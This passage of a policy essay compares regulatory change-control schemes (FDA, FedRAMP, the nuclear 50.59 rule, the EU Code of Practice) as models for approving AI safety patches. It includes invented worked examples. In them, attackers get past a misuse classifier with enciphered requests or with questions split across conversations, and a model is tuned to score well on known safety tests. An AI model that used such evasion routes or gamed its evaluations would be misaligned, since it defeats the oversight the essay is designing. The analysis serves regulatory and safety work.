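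The FDA has to authorise an American device maker's plan, but an EU vendor of hiring software that assesses its own product could write a vague plan and approve it itself. An authority might reject the plan later, after several updates had reached users.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but warn that in the United States, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

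### FedRAMP's move from permission to notice

Under FedRAMP's older process, *Significant Changes*, agency officials had to review and approve every change that wasn't routine. FedRAMP now considers that requirement harmful. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the need for permission one of the largest historical incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for the government. On this account, companies kept the government's version separate so that they could improve the other one freely.

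The new rules sort changes into classes that are the same for every provider. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets these requirements:

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Replacing a flawed component with a better version of the same thing | Keep a record, with no notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
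| Transformative | Adding an AI feature that trains on federal data | Send initial plans 30 business days before starting and final plans 10 days before, then report within 5 days of finishing and of completing the checks |
| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Undergo a new assessment |

Providers classify their own changes. They must keep records of how they classified them, including routine ones, and FedRAMP can ask to see these records. In each notice, the provider explains the classification and names the person who approved the change. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to go back to seeking approval in advance.

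Giving notice of an adaptive change takes little effort and doesn't delay the change, so a provider gains little by calling it routine. A provider has a stronger incentive to call a transformative change adaptive, because this avoids a wait of about six weeks, which is longer than the 20-day reassessment in the earlier worked example. In an emergency or security incident, however, a provider can make a transformative change immediately and complete the notices and assessment afterwards.

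Providers could adopt these rules voluntarily from 4 July 2026. Existing providers must follow them from 1 January 2027, although those certified under Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two routes, have a grace period until 1 June. FedRAMP wanted most Rev5 providers to adopt the notification process by the end of 2026. Reaching that uptake target would not show that security fixes arrive sooner or that providers classify changes honestly.

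The categories also need adjusting to cover AI behaviour. They concern the security of federal data, so an update that made a chatbot more willing to help with fraud could count as routine if it left the data as secure as before.

### A plan for a misuse classifier

No AI law discussed so far provides for a regulator to approve a change plan for a frontier model. As Schnurr notes, general-purpose systems usually lack the initial conformity assessment that such a plan would build on. A developer in California could put a plan in its published safety framework, but no regulator would have approved it.

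Suppose a regulator could approve one. The developer runs a separate classifier that gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.80 or more. It covers five kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The approved version blocks 4,800 of 5,000 dangerous test requests and 100 of 20,000 harmless ones that resemble them. A plan with invented figures might look like this:

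| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new examples of the same five kinds of misuse, or moving the blocking score within the range 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Fixed tests | The same 25,000 requests, half of them kept secret by an outside laboratory, and 500 harmless agent tasks |
| Test of the repair | At least 200 new requests that exploit the flaw |
| Numerical limits | At least 4,750 dangerous requests blocked, including 900 of the 1,000 for each kind of misuse; at most 200 harmless requests blocked; at least 475 agent tasks completed; at least 80 per cent of the requests that exploit the flaw blocked |
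| Staged release | 1 per cent of traffic for a day, 10 per cent for a day, then all traffic |
| Rollback | Restore the old classifier within an hour if the new one blocks less than half, or more than double, the share of requests that the old one blocks on similar traffic |
| Log | The version, date, reason, approver, release times, rollbacks and all test results, including failed attempts |

The limits are fixed numbers, so the developer can't lower the standard gradually. If each update could instead let through up to 50 more dangerous requests than the previous one, ten updates could add 500. The log includes failed attempts because a developer that tests 20 versions and releases the one with the best score will probably overestimate how well that version works on new requests.

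Suppose users discover that the classifier misses dangerous requests written in a simple cipher. The developer retrains it on enciphered examples. The new version blocks 4,830 dangerous requests, including at least 930 for each kind of misuse, and it also blocks 150 harmless ones. It blocks 180 of 200 enciphered requests, up from 40, and completes 490 agent tasks. Retraining is a permitted change and the results are within every limit, so the developer can begin the release that day and finish it two days later.

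Now suppose attackers spread a dangerous question over several conversations that each look innocent, and the developer wants the classifier to read a user's earlier conversations. The plan doesn't permit this new kind of input. The fixed tests wouldn't reveal its side effects because they contain only single requests. For example, the classifier might start blocking a nurse because she asked about poisons last month. This fix therefore needs a review, even though its purpose is safety. Meanwhile, the developer could lower the blocking score to 0.70 if the stricter setting passes the tests, which might catch some of the attacks.

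A plan can considerably change the developer's incentives. In the earlier worked example, the patch was worth $30,000 a day to the developer for 60 days. If the plan's tests take one day and cost $50,000, and the two-day staged release counts as a full delay, the developer gets 57 days of benefit by following the plan, worth $1.66 million after the cost of the tests. The developer would prefer following the plan to shipping the patch immediately without the tests once the expected penalty exceeded $0.14 million. Under the expensive reassessment, even a penalty above $1.8 million only made the developer delay the patch.

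Even if approving the plan cost $1.5 million, as much as that reassessment, the developer would recover the money with the first such patch. A developer that never needed a patch of that type would have wasted the money, which may help explain why so few device makers have plans.

### Where plans can fail

A company that wants to hide large changes could write a vague plan instead of mislabelling updates later. If the classifier plan permitted "improvements", the developer might stop blocking cyberattacks altogether and call this an improvement because fewer customers complained. The FDA guards against this by asking manufacturers to list a few specific changes and link each to a test. It also reads the plan before any update exists, and a vague clause in one document is easier to spot than a false label among hundreds of updates. If the manufacturer doesn't fix the plan's faults, it can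 withdraw the plan, and the FDA can then authorise the device without it.

These protections depend on an outsider reading the plan, so they are much weaker where a provider assesses itself. Numerical limits help only with what the tests measure, so a classifier could pass all the tests above and still get worse in a language they omit. The laboratory could reduce this problem by changing some of its secret requests, as long as it also retested the approved version on the new ones.

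A plan with narrow limits may omit a fix the developer later needs. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. OpenAI could probably have planned for restoring an older model after a bad update, but Anthropic might not have foreseen the need to restrict web fetching. A plan that covers only the common repairs is still useful, because the developer can take the others through the ordinary process. After an unforeseen fix, the regulator could add that type of change to the plan so the next one is quicker. American device makers can also release most ordinary security patches without a plan.

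Approving a plan also takes time. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that FDA officials were still working out which changes they could allow when the agency drafted guidance for devices in general, and that they urged manufacturers to talk to them early. Much of this work happens before anyone knows of a flaw, so users aren't waiting for a repair in the meantime. But they may wait longer for the product itself, because the FDA reviews the device and the plan together.

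Frontier models change too quickly for a slow approval process. At the recent pace of Opus launches, Anthropic might replace a model before it could use a plan that took a regulator 90 days to approve. Approving a plan for the classifier would make more sense, because a classifier can serve several models in turn. The results for single requests would remain valid for a new model, because the classifier scores those requests without input from the model. The developer would have to repeat the agent tasks, since a new model may respond differently when the classifier blocks one of its steps.

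## Exemptions for safety fixes and triggers based on risk

A change plan helps only with repairs that somebody foresaw. Regulators can let other fixes through quickly in two ways. A safety exemption lets developers ship safety patches without reassessment, or before it is finished. A risk-based trigger requires reassessment only for changes that affect risk in a specified way, whatever their size, method or name.

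### Warnings first, approval later

American drug makers generally need the FDA's approval before they make an important change to a drug's label. But under 21 CFR 314.70(c)(6), a company with new evidence of a danger can add or strengthen a warning as soon as the FDA has received its application. The FDA reviews the wording afterwards and can reject it. A company can also use the exception to delete an unsupported claim that the drug works, but not to soften a warning.

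A similar rule, 21 CFR 814.39(d), covers medical devices in the FDA's strictest approval category. Once the FDA acknowledges its application, a manufacturer can strengthen warnings and instructions, or add tests and quality controls in the factory. It needs new information showing that the change makes the device or its use safer. The rule does not list design changes, so Guidant's redesigned defibrillator would probably not have qualified, even though the new design removed a dangerous short circuit.

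Tightening an AI filter is fairly similar to strengthening a warning. A developer could show that the change only adds protection by replaying stored requests and checking that the new filter blocks every dangerous one that the old filter blocked. A retrained classifier will often fail this check. The one in the earlier plan blocked 4,830 dangerous test requests, up from 4,800, but it could have let through 20 that the old version blocked while catching 50 others. The developer could avoid the problem by running both classifiers and blocking whatever either flags. This would also block more harmless requests, much as a label with too many warnings can discourage doctors from prescribing a useful drug.

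An exemption could change the outcome of the earlier worked example, in which a developer facing a $1.5 million, 20-day reassessment and an expected penalty of $2 million held back its patch. If the developer could ship first and complete the same reassessment afterwards, it would gain $1.8 million from 60 days of benefit and pay $1.5 million, so it would declare the patch immediately. It would still prefer a false label if the expected penalty were below $1.5 million, because the exemption removes the delay but not the cost of the reassessment.

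### How the power to act creates liability

In 2000 Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and nausea. Staff injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. The label warned of this danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. When Levine sued, Wyeth argued that a state court could not require a label different from the one the FDA had approved.

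The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wyeth v. Levine* in 2009, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval and there was no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court reached the opposite result for generic drugs, because their makers have to copy the brand-name label and can't use the exception on their own. Patients therefore could not sue them under state law for failing to strengthen the label.

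An AI developer that must pass a reassessment before shipping a patch could similarly argue that the law prevented it from protecting users. An exemption would weaken that defence and give the developer another reason to patch quickly. The exemption might also lead the developer to tighten filters based on weak evidence, mainly to protect itself in court. Both rulings concern drug labels, and courts may treat AI models differently.

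### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, from baby monitors to apps. Its definition of a substantial modification, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*, resembles the AI Act's. The definition covers any change that affects a product's compliance with the essential security requirements or modifies the purpose for which the product was assessed. As with the AI Act, this leaves it unclear whether a patch that improves a product counts as a substantial modification.

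The Commission has now largely resolved that doubt for security updates. It published guidance with 67 practical examples on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that software updates are not usually substantial if they neither change the product's purpose nor introduce new security risks. A security update may still be substantial if it creates risks that the original risk assessment did not foresee, for instance by materially altering the product's boundaries or the other software it depends on.

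If an app crashes when it receives a file with a very long name, a patch that rejects such names would normally fall outside the definition of a substantial modification, even if the manufacturer had to rewrite a lot of code. If the manufacturer instead replaces a weak login with a login service run by another company, the new login may be much safer, but the app now depends on an outside service. The patch may count as a substantial modification if the original risk assessment did not foresee that dependence.

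Manufacturers can't avoid the test by bundling a new feature with a security fix, because the test applies whether they ship the feature separately or with the fix. The act's recitals, reproduced by Springlex (2024), give the example of a new input element in an application, which can offer attackers another way in.

The act's reporting rules also don't require manufacturers to get permission before releasing a fix. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so a manufacturer can release the fix before it finishes reporting. The main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, so there is no record yet of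 how manufacturers classify their updates.

Schnurr recommends aligning the AI Act's concept of substantial modification as far as possible with the Cyber Resilience Act's. He thinks the guidance is useful mainly for its method, because that Act deals only with cybersecurity. Retraining a hiring tool could make it less fair to older applicants without changing its boundaries or giving attackers new opportunities. An AI version of the test would also have to cover such changes in behaviour.

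### How nuclear operators screen their own changes

American nuclear plants have long worked under a risk-based trigger. The rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets an operator change its plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if the change passes certain tests. The operator applies them itself. Under the industry's guidance, it first asks whether the change could adversely affect a function that the plant's safety report relies on. If so, it has to answer eight questions:

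1. Would accidents already covered in the safety report become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would malfunctions of important safety equipment become more than minimally more likely?
3. Would the consequences of those accidents become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of those malfunctions become more than minimally worse?
5. Could the change cause a new type of accident?
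6. Could it cause a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety report?
7. Would it exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. Would it depart from the calculation methods in the safety report?

The operator needs a licence amendment before making the change if any answer is yes, or if the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are part of the licence. Otherwise it can proceed, but it must keep a written evaluation and send the commission a summary at least every two years. Before a 1999 revision added the words "more than minimal", even a tiny possible increase in risk could require permission.

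The sixth question caused trouble when plants wanted to replace analogue controls with digital ones. Two digital controllers with the same software may fail together because of one bug, whereas two analogue controllers will usually fail at different times. An operator might consider a shared failure too unlikely to count, while an inspector might see it as a malfunction with a new result. In May 2018 the commission's staff supplemented their 2002 guidance to explain how operators could show that such a failure was sufficiently unlikely. The supplement was not aimed at replacing the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency. The need for the supplement suggests that a risk-based question can still leave operators unsure, though it does not show how many upgrades they postponed.

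This problem is worse for AI models because every copy has the same weights, so a faulty update can fail in the same way for millions of users at once. AI developers also often lack anything like a plant's safety report, which lists the accidents that engineers have already analysed. Without such a list, a developer would struggle to tell whether an update could cause a new type of failure.

### When the Code of Practice requires a new assessment

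Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice at least have a Model Report to compare an update with. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires them to revise the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Such grounds include a serious incident, a material change in how people use the model, and a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computing power for generating answers.

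The deadline for updating the report depends on what triggered the update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change, which is stricter than California's rule. If the developer discovers something, such as an incident, it should update the report within a reasonable time.

A safety patch that only reduces risk should not undermine the justification, so the developer could probably release it immediately. The flaw being patched may well undermine the justification, but the developer can update the justification after releasing the patch. The Code's instruction to address serious incidents continuously supports this reading. But the Code contains no explicit exemption for safety patches, and a cautious lawyer might treat a large retraining as a material change whatever its purpose.

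In a full assessment, the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and reduces any that are not before assessing them again. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. Evaluation teams should have enough time, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, about two-fifths to two-thirds of the time between recent Opus launches. A developer could argue for less time when it repeats a familiar test, because the appropriate time depends partly on how new the method is.

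If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The assessment itself is still required.

Between full assessments, developers must run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. They choose the trigger points for these evaluations, using measures such as time, training compute or user access, and justify them in their safety framework. Poor results can lead to a deeper assessment. This is a sensible way to check small updates, but how well it works depends on where each developer sets the trigger points.

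The duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must meet three conditions for each risk:

- It does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
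- The developer knows of no other difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, such as weaker safeguards.

A model that meets these conditions does not need independent outside evaluators, a published summary of its report or the six-monthly updates discussed below. The benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, so they may miss a model that is no more capable but more willing to help criminals. The third condition covers that case only if the developer knows about the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor on two of three cybersecurity tests, so the choice of benchmarks could determine whether a model qualifies.

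### Different duties for different changes

Abraham and Bucknall would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each linked to a different duty:

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model fully again |
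| Drift | A measurable shift in the model's answers across many prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, routing, tools or similar parts | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger would cover many changes that a rule about model weights does not, including both of the October 2026 changes to Anthropic's agents. A log entry is also easy to write, so developers would have little reason to hide or delay a small change.

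The capability trigger could delay safety patches because it applies to any significant change in refusals, including a patch that makes a model refuse many more dangerous requests. Abraham and Bucknall do not specify whether the developer could release such a patch before completing the new evaluation. A regulator could avoid this delay by requiring the evaluation before release only when refusals of dangerous requests fall or refusals of harmless ones rise sharply.

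They describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter most. Their proposal also works best for models that developers host themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change a copy without telling the developer.

### Reports at fixed intervals

Developers and regulators also disagree about whether developers should have to report when nothing important seems to have happened. Under the Code, developers must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

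Some in the industry opposed routine reports while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to assessing every six months whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The paper names no author, so it is unclear which companies it represents. It calls these assessments "not risk-based" and warns that they would take safety engineers away from more useful work to produce redundant documents. It proposes that developers update their Model Reports when they decide that "major shifts in a model's risk profile" make it necessary.

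The objection has some force, because a developer that spends weeks confirming that an unchanged model is still safe has less time to repair an unsafe one. The final Code partly addresses this. Developers must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, and an unchanged model doesn't need a six-monthly report.

But a rule that relies on developers to notice major shifts will fail when they miss one, as OpenAI did at first with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Risk can also change while the model stays the same, for example when attackers share a new way around its safeguards. A review due on a fixed date doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about whether a report is needed, so a developer can't avoid it by describing its changes as minor.

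Reviews at fixed intervals are slow to catch problems, however. If a problem starts at a random time, the next six-monthly review will come three months later on average, so such reviews suit gradual changes much better than emergencies. Developers also replace their best models so often that these reviews may rarely come due.

The total burden depends on how many companies have to report. The drafters state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might soon meet the AI Act's computing threshold. Six-monthly reports seem reasonable for a dozen large companies but would be harder to justify for many smaller ones.

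### Reviewing small changes together

As a compromise, Schnurr's paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe suggests generally keeping routine changes to high-risk systems outside the substantial modification rules, so providers could make them without a new conformity assessment. If the AI Office worried that this would weaken the rules, it could add a cumulative review, a periodic check of whether many small changes together amount to a substantial one. Schnurr cautions that the AI Office should weigh the benefit of this review against the extra compliance work.

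The centre's corporate members, such as Apple and Microsoft, could benefit if fewer updates counted as substantial. But the paper states that its views are Schnurr's own, and the cumulative review would add a duty that companies might prefer to avoid. Schnurr does not propose how often the review should happen, who should do it or which version the updated model should be compared with.

The most important choice in a risk-based trigger is which earlier version an update is compared with. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of dangerous requests, and each of ten updates lowers that share by 0.3 percentage points. Every update looks harmless if the developer compares it only with the version before it, but a comparison with the original shows that refusals have fallen to 87 per cent. A service that received 100,000 dangerous requests a month would then answer 13,000 of them instead of 10,000.

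Small changes are also very hard to measure one at a time. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate, a test needs about 840 requests to reliably detect a change of 3 points, but about 84,000 to detect a change of 0.3 points. One comparison with the original can therefore use far fewer requests to detect a decline that ten separate tests would probably miss.

The nuclear rule shows how the wording of a limit on each change affects how much risk can build up over many changes. The industry's guidance generally treats an increase of up to 10 per cent in the frequency of an accident as minimal. Ten such increases would make the accident about 2.6 times as frequent. For the consequences of an accident, each change can use up at most 10 per cent of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. If each of ten changes used the full 10 per cent, about 35 per cent of the original margin would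 be left. An AI regulator could limit small declines by letting each update use only a fraction of the remaining distance to a fixed minimum.

A cumulative review needs a working copy of the original version. The Code requires developers to keep documents about a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release, but its list of what to keep does not mention the model itself. A developer that deleted the old weights would have to rely on old test results, which can't show how the original would have answered new questions. The review should also take place before the original model is withdrawn, because customers may be unable to return to it afterward.

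### Three updates under each design

Three invented updates show how these designs differ. The first is the urgent repair from the earlier plan, which retrains a classifier to block dangerous requests written in a cipher. The second retrains a model to stop helping with payment fraud, but also makes it much better at finding security flaws in software. The third is the series of ten small changes described above. The table assumes that a regulator has adapted each design to AI.

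| Design | Who decides first | Classifier repair | Fix that adds capability | Ten small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption modelled on the drug rule | Developer, with regulator's review afterwards | Ships once the regulator has the application | Falls outside the exemption | Fall outside, unless each strengthens safety |
| Cyber Resilience Act test | Developer | Normally ships without a new assessment | Needs a new assessment if it adds unforeseen risk | May add up if judged against the original assessment |
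| Nuclear test | Developer, with records for inspectors | Ships if it weakens no safety function | Needs permission first | Can pass one at a time |
| Code of Practice | Developer | Probably ships at once, with any report afterwards | Waits for the developer's full assessment | Reviewed after six months, with exceptions |
| Abraham and Bucknall's triggers | Developer, using set tests | Logged, but may also need a full evaluation | Needs a full evaluation | Logged, with new documents if drift is large enough |
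| Schnurr's proposal | Provider | Ships if it counts as routine | Needs a new assessment if substantial | Reviewed together |

Most of the designs allow the classifier repair to ship quickly, provided it does not weaken protection elsewhere. The exemption is the clearest design for the developer, who knows in advance that the repair can ship. But somebody still has to check that the change is a safety fix, because a developer could describe a new feature as one, just as it could describe a major change as minor. The reviewer should therefore look at what the patch does as well as why the developer made it.

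The second update should wait under all six designs, which leaves users exposed to the fraud problem in the meantime. The developer could add a temporary filter against payment fraud or retrain the old weights without the new capability. Neither is certain to work, because a filter may miss many cases and retraining can have side effects. Still, a rule that delays the combined update gives the developer a useful reason to keep safety fixes separate from new capabilities.

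None of the designs handles the ten small changes well without a fixed point of comparison. The nuclear test compares each change with the operator's most recently updated safety report, so the baseline changes along with the plant. The Code's test for similarly safe models has a related weakness, because it does not require a developer to keep using the same reference model. Abraham and Bucknall's log would at least give a reviewer a list of the changes.

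Rotating the tests or keeping some secret, as Abraham and Bucknall suggest, would not entirely stop developers from tuning their models to the tests. A regulator could look for such tuning by comparing results on known and secret tests of similar difficulty. If a model refused 98 per cent of the known dangerous requests but only 80 per cent of the secret ones, the developer had probably tuned it to the known set, even if unintentionally.

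Outside researchers could help by testing models with their own questions, but providers' terms of service often restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. To qualify, researchers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. This notice should come after testing, because a provider told in advance could temporarily tighten its filters.
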